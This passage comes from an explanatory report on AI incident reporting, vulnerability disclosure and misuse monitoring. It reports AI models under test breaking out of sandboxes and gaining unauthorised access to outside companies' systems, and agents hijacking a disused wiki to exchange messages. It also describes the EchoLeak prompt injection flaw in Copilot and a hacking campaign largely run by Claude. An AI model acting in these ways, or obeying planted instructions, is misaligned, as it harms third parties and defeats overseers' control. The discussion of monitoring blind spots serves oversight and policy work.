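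Staffing may limit how much the AI Office can check. Its safety unit has just over 40 people, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, while the experts who led the drafting of the code had recommended 100.

### The testing incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI didn't know what had happened until Hugging Face published a post about it. If so, OpenAI's own monitoring failed to detect the intrusion. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on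 21 July and also informed the AI Office.

Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company found the cases by reviewing records of its own tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for those tests, and that a configuration error in an outside company's test environment let the models reach the internet.

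The review, which used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test records, missed a case. Anthropic found this fourth intrusion in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The intrusion dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then widened its search to 481 million records and found no more cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The evidence had existed for seven months before anyone looked at it, but under the code the five-day deadline would have started only in August.

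Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, in which models under test had entered real companies' systems (CNN, August 2026; The Indian Express, September 2026). No report from either company to the AI Office appears to be public.

Anthropic's position is less clear than OpenAI's. The AI Office sent both companies requests for information after finding the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The requests show that Anthropic had disclosed some documents, but not that it had filed a formal incident report.

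OpenAI did file an incident report about another case, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to exchange messages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the report but would not give its date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The takeover happened in the spring, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met its deadline without knowing the report's date and when the company found out about the takeover.

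### Whether the rules cover harm during testing

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The argument that it does not apply starts with the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market.

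The Act's definition of a serious incident, as quoted by DLA Piper, refers to an AI *system* and does not list a break-in among the harms. The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the Act's definitions prevail where the two differ. A developer could therefore argue that it need not report an intrusion that caused no serious damage. This argument is weaker if the model reached personal data, because data protection law protects a fundamental right.

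There are also good arguments that the rules apply. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The code extends incident reporting to the "entire model lifecycle", including development before release. It also generally treats different versions of a model as one model, even those with few or no safeguards, so a released model would still be covered if its provider switched off the safeguards for a test. One of the models in the Hugging Face case, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies.

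Bastians and Herbosch conclude that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This seems right, because the rules probably cover tests on a model that customers can already buy but may not cover tests on an unreleased one. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 could well be an example of the latter. A gap before release matters because that is when a developer knows least about a model and often tests it with the safeguards off.

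Post-market monitoring starts when a model is released, so it would miss problems that occur during the developer's tests before then. A developer would need to monitor its own tests as closely as its customers' use, for example by raising an alarm whenever a model that should be offline reaches the internet.

### California, New York and the White House

In July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents with general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Two US states have since passed laws for developers of the most capable models. The table shows the laws' main incident duties as enacted.

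| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What to report | Theft of a model, or loss of control over it, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases where a model deceives its developer | Largely the same kinds of event |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
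| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

New York's deadline is shorter than the EU's for most incidents, but both state laws cover fewer events. The testing incidents injured nobody as far as is known, so California's definition would probably not cover them unless a model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. But California requires large developers to send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, whether or not a product is on the market.

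The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, and until then the auditors will have no agreed standard to check against.

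### Objections from developers and critics

Developers have reason to worry about trade secrets, because the AI Office receives the Model Report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The report includes test results and plans for the next six months, which would be useful to competitors. However, the Act binds the AI Office to confidentiality, and companies can remove sensitive commercial information from what they publish. The remaining risk is a leak or break-in at the AI Office.

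Concern about legal exposure is harder to answer, because a report describes what went wrong and why, which is what a victim's lawyer would want to know. The Commission makes clear that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But a victim can still sue over the same facts, and Bot Mutiny lists a lawsuit over the Hugging Face case. A company that stays silent may still end up worse off if the victim finds out first, as Hugging Face did.

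Complying with the code takes considerable work, but that work falls on some of the world's richest companies. Smaller developers can give less detail, and a company does not have to repeat an assessment that is still valid. The six-monthly updates may save work if they keep the records in order. Overlap is a better complaint, since one incident could soon require reports to the EU, California and New York on different deadlines.

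Critics object that developers largely assess themselves. Each company defines what level of risk is acceptable, tests its own model against that level and decides whether to go ahead. Supporters reply that the AI Office can now demand the evidence and run its own tests, and that outside evaluators have access too. But outside testing carries its own risks. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

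Critics also point out that the public learns little. Gao Ya's article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face case from a company's blog post. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European policy research centre cep, calls companies' willingness to disclose "a weak foundation for a security regime". It points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified aircraft.

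The code requires companies to publish summaries of their Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it doesn't require them to publish incident reports. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed account of an intrusion could help the next attacker. But the AI Office could publish the date, the model, the type of harm and whether the report arrived on time, because these details wouldn't help attackers.

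## A vulnerability: the data leak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It reads a user's emails, files and chats to answer questions and write drafts. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that text from outside an organisation could make the assistant disclose a user's data. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

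Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and knows of nobody who exploited it, so there was no serious incident of the kind the EU's AI rules require companies to report. Microsoft and the company that found the flaw instead followed coordinated disclosure, the software industry's usual procedure for newly found flaws. The finder tells the supplier privately, and both keep the details secret until a fix is ready.

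### From private report to public notice

According to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft's security response centre soon after finding it. A private report gives the supplier time to act before attackers learn about the problem.

The next stage is triage, in which the supplier's staff try to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and find the people who can fix it. Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss told Fortune that this took a while because the flaw was so new that Aim had to explain it to Microsoft's teams. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an online copy of the public vulnerability record, shows that Microsoft reserved an official number for the flaw on 9 April.

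Microsoft tried a first fix in April but found further problems around the flaw in May. It finished the patch that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, the company could install the patch for every customer at once.

The last stage, publication, came on 11 June, when Microsoft issued a notice and Aim released its research. According to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, Microsoft rated the flaw critical, stated that nobody had exploited it and told customers they didn't need to do anything. The company published the notice only for transparency.

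Gruss called five months very long for a fix. He told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default settings left most organisations at risk during that time. They couldn't restrict the assistant's access because they didn't know about the problem. But a public warning would also have alerted attackers. Some researchers limit the secrecy by publishing after a fixed period, often 90 days. If Aim had done so, the details would have come out around April, before Microsoft had a complete fix.

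Microsoft's assurance that nobody exploited the flaw is plausible, and Gruss knew of no customer that attackers had targeted. However, he told Fortune that a victim could not have traced what happened. The evidence would mostly be in Microsoft's logs, which outsiders can't check. A cautious customer should therefore record "no known exploitation" rather than "no exploitation".

### What the numbers and scores mean

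Several public systems describe the same flaw, each for a different purpose.

| System | Purpose | Entry for EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) | Gives each flaw a unique number | CVE-2025-32711 |
| Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) | Sorts flaws by type | CWE-74, injection |
| Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) | Scores severity from 0 to 10 | 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft; 7.5 (high) from NIST |
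| Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) | Helps organisations decide how urgently to act | Exploitation "none"; technical impact "total" |
| Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | Estimates the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days | About 7% in November 2026 |

A CVE number lets Microsoft, Aim and a customer's IT manager be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Microsoft assigns these numbers for its own products. Cloud companies used to keep quiet about flaws that customers didn't have to patch themselves. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft promised to number all critical flaws in its cloud services. It cited a new CVE rule that favours publication if a flaw could cause significant harm, even if nobody else needs to act. Microsoft made this promise a year before EchoLeak, which might otherwise have had no official record.

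The severity score comes from a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker needs a password. Microsoft and NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, agreed that an attack on Copilot would be easy, would need no help from the user and could expose a lot of data. Microsoft also answered that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component and that an attacker might alter some data, while NIST answered no to both. Microsoft seems right about the spread, since Copilot can reach files and messages in other services. Microsoft's promise covers only critical flaws, so if it had agreed with NIST's score of 7.5, it might not have told customers about this one.

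The EPSS figure is also odd, because it puts the chance of exploitation at about 7% a year and a half after Microsoft patched the only copy of the service. Attackers may still try, but they can't succeed if the patch works.

Customers can't easily check that it does. For a program on their own computers, they could compare its version number with the versions in the record. The EchoLeak record gives no version numbers or date for the fix.

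### Why AI flaws fit these systems poorly

CVE and CVSS come from conventional software, in which the same input normally produces the same result. A language model can refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth. If an attack works once in 20 attempts, a supplier that tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing it fail every time, and may close the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found five that exclude AI problems because they are hard to reproduce. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a risk score for AI, cites research showing that CVSS scoring also has limits when a system's behaviour changes over time or varies between runs.

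A patch for an AI flaw may also reduce the risk without removing it. Gruss traces EchoLeak to the basic design of AI agents, which process trusted instructions and untrusted text together. He told Fortune that a lasting solution would require redesigning either the models or the applications around them. Microsoft's patch may well have stopped the attack that Aim found, but similar flaws have followed. *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw in Word's Copilot, published in October 2025, that also let outsiders obtain information and also scored 9.3. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced another in May 2026 under the same title as the EchoLeak notice, and Microsoft used that title again for a further flaw that year. The notices don't establish a common cause, but customers who took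 "fully mitigated" in June 2025 to mean that the problem was over were too optimistic.

The same design flaw can affect products from many companies. The EchoLeak record lists only Microsoft 365 Copilot, so another software company that searched the CVE list for its own product would find no warning about the flaw. Gruss feared that Salesforce's agents and an Anthropic protocol that connects assistants to other applications could have similar weaknesses. The garden chain's CV tool has a related problem when an applicant hides instructions in white text.

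Suppliers also disagree about which AI problems are security flaws. The policies that Piao and colleagues studied almost always accept reports of unauthorised access to data. They accept prompt injection, which uses planted instructions to manipulate a model, ten times and exclude it four times. They accept jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules, three times and exclude them eight times. They accept hallucinations, in which a model makes things up, once and exclude them six times. Google says it excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent entirely.

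This is partly reasonable, because a security team can close a hole through which data escapes but can't do much with a report that a chatbot got a date wrong. EchoLeak was an easy case because private data could leave the organisation. A security team might reject a report that a CV tool scores women too low, because no data leaks, even though the harm is greater than that of many minor bugs. Piao and colleagues found that most public AI incidents concern harmful content, while suppliers' policies concentrate on technical flaws. Someone who finds harmful content or bias may not know where to report it, a difficulty that practitioners have also described to NIST.

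The classification of EchoLeak has changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), last modified that August, lists it as command injection, a type that predates language models. Microsoft's entry now uses the broader category of injection. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reported that AI still lacked a widely accepted standard for categorising its weaknesses.

### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

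*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed three changes to how flaws in general-purpose AI are tested for and reported. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules for testing. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules (a "safe harbour"). A shared system would send each report to every company the flaw might affect.

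The shared system would have made the biggest difference to EchoLeak. Other companies with similar assistants could have started checking them in early 2025, whereas Gruss could only hope that they would "wake up" when Aim published in June. But each additional company that knows about an unfixed flaw could leak the details. A sensible compromise would be to warn other suppliers about the general type of weakness and share the working attack only with the first supplier.

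Accepting a wider range of flaws also has a drawback, because staff who must read thousands of complaints about bad answers may take longer to reach a data leak. Google handles this with a separate channel for abuse risks.

Companies have adopted parts of these proposals, and some had begun before Longpre and colleagues published. Piao and colleagues report that more than fifteen companies updated their AI reporting rules between January and August 2025, and seven of them addressed AI flaws for the first time. Two thirds of the policies that mention AI include a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. However, only 18% of the companies mention AI in their policies, and 36% offer no way to report a flaw. The EU code of practice goes further for the most capable models by protecting independent evaluators who follow its rules. There has been less progress on the standard form, which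 is unsurprising while researchers still disagree about the categories.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU has built a shared reporting system for a narrower group of flaws. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) note in *Get Ready* that disclosure had mostly been voluntary until then, and they expect the duty to put more pressure on companies to fix flaws. The table shows the deadlines from *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

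| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Notification with an initial assessment | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available | Within one month after the notification |

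A customer's complaint or a news article can start the reporting deadline, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026). The law firm adds that the reporting duty covers products the manufacturer no longer supports, which matters for AI tools that customers still use after a company has stopped updating them.

Manufacturers file each report once, on a platform run by ENISA. The report goes to ENISA and to the security response team in the manufacturer's home country, which passes it on to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale. A platform that holds details of unfixed flaws is an obvious target for attackers. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the home-country team can delay sharing a report in exceptional circumstances if there are good security reasons.

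The Act applies to "products with digital elements", which include apps and computer programs, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). It therefore covers an AI assistant that customers install on a laptop or phone. The model usually runs in the cloud, but Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that remote processing counts if the product can't perform one of its functions without it, so the Act probably covers Copilot in Word and in its phone app. A chatbot available only on a website is harder to fit into the definition, and so is the garden chain's CV tool if recruiters open it in a browser. Even if the Act covers the tool, the manufacturer must do the reporting, so the chain would have nothing to file.

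Microsoft would not have had to report EchoLeak even if the Act had applied in 2025. Manufacturers don't have to report flaws they patch before anyone exploits them, according to TechTarget. This keeps the number of reports manageable, but it means the new deadlines would not have shortened Microsoft's five-month response or required a notice to customers. The Act's full product rules apply from December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

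### More flaws and less time to fix them

Reports of new flaws submitted to the CVE system rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and those in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier, according to NIST (2026). NIST doesn't say how many of these flaws AI found. But the Associated Press (November 2026), in "Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...", reported that organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had discovered, and that the patches could cause faults.

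AI makes it riskier to keep a flaw secret for long. If a researcher's AI can find a flaw in an afternoon, an attacker's AI may find it the next day, so a supplier can no longer count on it staying secret for five months. Suppliers therefore have reason to patch serious flaws faster, while minor ones may wait longer as the backlog grows. Faster patches also get less testing. Microsoft's first fix for EchoLeak was incomplete even though the company took about three months to produce it.

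Customers also get less help deciding what is urgent. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, a record, and still fell behind. In April 2026 it began prioritising the most important flaws and stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the supplier had already provided one. A customer reading about a flaw like EchoLeak today would probably see only Microsoft's score of 9.3. In that case Microsoft's score was higher than NIST's, but another supplier might be tempted to understate the severity of its own flaws.

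### What the customer should record

Suppose the garden chain's personnel department started using Copilot on 3 February 2025, and its IT manager read in June that EchoLeak required no action from customers. The chain would have nothing to patch, but it would still have to consider what the assistant could have disclosed. Security Point Break (2026), a security blog, likewise says of later flaws in Microsoft's cloud that customers remain responsible for their settings and the data they expose.

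The notice might never reach the person who keeps the impact assessment, because Microsoft lets customers filter out notices that require no action. The filter saves time for a team that installs patches. The IT manager could use it for patching and still forward every Copilot notice to the compliance manager. Some Copilot notices do require action, such as Microsoft's *M365 Copilot for iOS Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026). The chain should also count such notices among its reassessment triggers.

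The compliance manager could then add an entry like this one to the assessment:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 staff used Copilot between 3 February and the final fix in May (exact date unknown). It could read the recruitment mailbox, 2,300 CVs and 40 sickness files. No known exploitation; we have asked Microsoft what its logs would show. |
| Interim limits | From 12 June, Copilot has no access to the recruitment mailbox, CVs or sickness files. |
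| Retest | By 26 June, IT puts an invented sickness file among the real ones and asks Copilot for its contents 60 times, in varied wording. Any disclosure is a failure. |
| Date of review | 11 December 2025, or on the next notice of a Copilot flaw, whichever comes first. |

The exposure entry describes what an attacker could have reached, because the chain can't know whether anyone reached it. The entry would also help the chain act quickly if evidence of an attack emerged later. The 40 sickness files deserve more attention than the 2,300 CVs, since a leaked diagnosis can do lasting harm to an employee.

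The retest checks the chain's own limits, and the chain can run it safely without recreating the attack. It uses 60 attempts because Copilot's answers vary. If all 60 fail to produce the file, the chain can be about 95% confident that such requests succeed less than 5% of the time. With only ten failed attempts, the rate could still be as high as about one in four. The test doesn't show whether Microsoft's patch works, so the chain should ask Microsoft how it tested the patch and whether it repeats the test after each change to the model.

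The October notice about Word's Copilot would have brought the review forward by two months. The chain would then have weighed two critical flaws in four months against the time Copilot saves. The chain might have restored Copilot's access to the CVs, because recruiters search them every day, and permanently excluded the sickness files, which staff rarely need.

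## Misuse: the hacking campaign Anthropic found on its own service

Microsoft could fix EchoLeak by changing its own software, but a developer has no such fix when a criminal uses software that works as intended. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its model Claude to break into other organisations' computers.

### What Anthropic found and did

In mid-September, Anthropic's monitoring detected suspicious activity in its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

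Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. According to the company's summary of the report, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. At its busiest, the operation sent thousands of requests, often several per second. The summary first gave the speed as thousands per second, and Anthropic corrected it a day later. Claude also made mistakes that hindered the hackers, such as reporting passwords that didn't work.

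During a ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. Banning accounts this way can alert the attackers, but waiting would have let the break-ins continue. Afterwards the company improved its classifiers for detecting hacking, began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier, and added the attack pattern to its policies on cyber harm. It published its report on 13 November, about two months after noticing the activity.

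Anthropic doesn't give a date for the hackers' first request. It says only that the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. Readers therefore can't work out how long the campaign ran unnoticed, which is probably the most useful thing to know about a monitoring system, but some of the break-ins succeeded in that time.

### What outsiders could check

Security experts complained mostly about missing evidence. Reports on hacking usually include "indicators of compromise", such as the attackers' tools and the addresses of their computers. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations can search their own records for these traces to check whether the same group attacked them. Anthropic published none. The security expert Kevin Beaumont criticised the omission, and the researcher Daniel Card called the announcement "a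 marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. A consultant described it as "90% Flex 10% Value" in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

Others doubted how much Claude had done by itself. Dan Tentler, cofounder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic says it based its 80-90% estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but it doesn't explain what the percentage measures. A person who made five decisions in a campaign of several thousand requests would have performed well under 1% of the actions, even if one of those decisions was whom to attack.

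Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that he couldn't disclose everything that pointed to China. SC Media added that victims may need to finish their own investigations before they speak publicly, and that governments are careful about naming a culprit. These are good reasons to withhold victims' names and some intelligence, but weaker reasons to withhold all the technical traces, which could have helped other victims.

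The basic claim was still plausible, since CyberScoop notes that researchers at New York University had already used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. The disclosure may have served as marketing, as critics charged, but it could also hurt Anthropic, because the company was admitting that a foreign government's hackers had used its product successfully.

Anthropic has since changed its practice, and its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, includes indicators of compromise for several groups. It also describes the 2025 campaign more cautiously, as the work of a "suspected" state-sponsored group, and reports that every class of attacker Anthropic investigated now works in a similar way. Google, however, had not seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents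 to steal credentials* (2026). Both companies can be right, because people still chose the targets in the cases Anthropic describes.

### How a developer looks for misuse

The first layer is usually a classifier, a model that reads a conversation and estimates whether it breaks the rules. It can block an answer immediately or flag the conversation for review. Matching files against digital fingerprints can detect known images of child sexual abuse without a classifier. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), this matching produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports the company sent to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse cases in the first half of 2026. Anthropic also uses a classifier to detect new images, which fingerprints can't identify.

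It is often hard to judge a user's intent from a single conversation, because a request to check a server for weak points could come from its owner or from an attacker. Developers therefore group related accounts and look at what they do over time. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach based on patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions".

Classifiers and account checks work best for misuse that somebody has already thought of. In December 2024 Anthropic presented a tool for finding the rest. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

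1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. The system groups conversations with similar summaries and discards groups that come from too few accounts.
3. Another model gives each group a title and a description, and a further check removes any that still contain private information.
4. Analysts browse the groups, from broad topics down to narrow ones, without reading the conversations.

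In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. It cost only about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

In one case, Clio grouped together requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic from many different accounts. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were being used together to produce spam, and removed them. Anthropic also ran Clio after giving Claude control of a computer desktop, and before the 2024 US elections, when it expected forms of misuse it couldn't predict.

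Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check the classifiers. They had a model rate how worrying each conversation was, then looked for groups of conversations where the ratings didn't match the classifiers' results. The classifiers had missed translations of sexually explicit text. They had also wrongly flagged fantasy-game statistics and requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs contain a lot of personal information. The software company behind the garden chain's CV tool should ask its model's developer about false flags on CVs, since one could interrupt the service for every employer that uses the tool.

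Human investigators take over when a case looks serious. They read flagged conversations, look for connected accounts and decide what to do. But Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months, according to the January 2026 edition of *System Trust and Reporting*. Automated systems must have handled most of those bans. The totals don't show whether misuse grew or Anthropic got better at finding it.

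Appeals give a rough idea of how often Anthropic bans accounts by mistake. It received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the appeals. The error rate across all bans could be much lower than 11%, because spammers with thousands of disposable accounts have little reason to appeal. Overturned bans could also undercount the mistakes, since some innocent people go elsewhere instead of appealing.

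Finally, developers use what they learn to improve detection. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the results to update its classifiers. About two thirds of the accounts had used AI to make hacking tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how Google also changes its classifiers and models in response to misuse.

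### Why most alarms are false

Serious misuse is rare, so most of the conversations flagged by even a very good classifier are harmless. A hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a month, 1 in 100,000 of them harmful, would have 100 harmful conversations a month. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones would flag 95 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones.

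It therefore catches 95 harmful conversations and misses five. But it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless conversations, or about 10,000, so fewer than 1% of the roughly 10,095 flags are correct. If an investigator needs ten minutes for each flag, the month's flags will take about 1,680 hours to review.

Suppose the company adds a second stage, in which a slower and more capable model rereads every flagged conversation with more context. This stage keeps 90% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the false alarms.

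| Stage | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the second stage | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

Investigators now have about 186 cases, or 31 hours of work, but the second stage also raises the number of harmful conversations missed from five to 14. The reduction in work depends on the second model making different mistakes from the first. If both tend to flag ordinary programming questions about security, the second stage might keep 10% of the false alarms. Investigators would then face about 1,000 false alarms, and only 8% of their cases would be real.

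Grouping conversations by account can help even more. Suppose the service has 500,000 users with 20 conversations each, and five users are responsible for all 100 harmful ones. If the company investigates only accounts with at least three flags, it will almost certainly catch all five. It could also expect to investigate fewer than one innocent account if false alarms were random, but they aren't, because a security engineer or crime novelist who triggers the classifier once will probably do it again. The rule also fails against someone who spreads the work over many accounts, or who needs only one conversation.

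The company can't easily find out how much it misses. After the first stage, five harmful conversations remain among almost 10 million unflagged ones. An employee would have to read a random sample of about two million to find one. The company can insert test conversations it knows are harmful and count how many the classifier catches, but this only measures how well it catches the kinds of misuse the company already knows about.

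### What a developer can't see

Intent is the hardest thing to infer. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't determine why someone makes a request, and that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. A complicated operation used to suggest that a government or a large criminal group was behind it. Anthropic's 2026 report finds that complexity is no longer a useful clue, because AI lets individuals run operations that once needed a skilled team.

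Developers can't always tell who is using an account. Criminals steal the digital keys that companies use to connect to AI services, then run their own work at those companies' expense. To the developer, the activity seems to come from a legitimate customer. Anthropic describes a political hacker who worked for a month entirely on stolen keys. Google has also found services that pool many accounts or constantly register new ones, so banning one account achieves little.

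OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several AI models, so each developer may see only a harmless-looking part of it. According to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), the accounts OpenAI banned in that period included some linked to Chinese law enforcement and others behind romance scams. Social networks and banks would have held much of the evidence about such schemes. This division of evidence is the best argument for sharing findings quickly, although a company that passes on a name after a false alarm could get an innocent person banned everywhere.

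Users sometimes carelessly supply the missing context themselves, but investigators can't count on it. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation in which people running invented American and Chinese immigrant personas also asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer may not see any misuse. Google suspects that a group linked to China installed such a model inside cloud systems it had broken into. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* notes that detection then depended more on the victim's security. The victim might notice an unexplained rise in computing costs. Better monitoring by commercial services could push more criminals towards open-weight models, but they would lose the convenience and abilities of the best commercial models.

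### The cost in privacy

To monitor for misuse, a company examines conversations in which people discuss their illnesses, marriages and employers. Most of the people whose conversations it flags have done nothing wrong. In the invented example, a second model reduces the number of harmless conversations that a human reviewer might read from about 10,000 to 100, so accuracy protects privacy as well as saving time.

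Summaries like Clio's also help protect privacy, but they protect it least in the most serious searches for misuse. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it turns off the rule that discards small groups, because that rule would hide a handful of people planning a crime. It can also trace results back to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report that only a few authorised staff can see these results.

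Even ordinary summaries may leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested their own copy of Clio and recovered medical histories from up to 65% of the artificial patient conversations they targeted. Anthropic, which now calls the system Anthropic Insights, reported after an outside audit that testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker.

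An impact assessment should therefore treat misuse monitoring itself as a source of harm. It should state who may read a flagged conversation, how long the developer keeps it, and how a user can challenge a ban. Business customers need the same information. Some have agreements that stop the developer from keeping any of their data. Anthropic excluded such customers from Clio, so their own monitoring matters more.

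### When to tell the police

In the espionage case, Anthropic was dealing with a crime in progress and had victims to warn. Deciding how to respond is much harder when a user has only written about violence.

In June 2025 OpenAI identified a ChatGPT account using what it called "automated tools and human investigations", according to CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. The conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned the account and considered telling the Canadian police, but decided the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.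 About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

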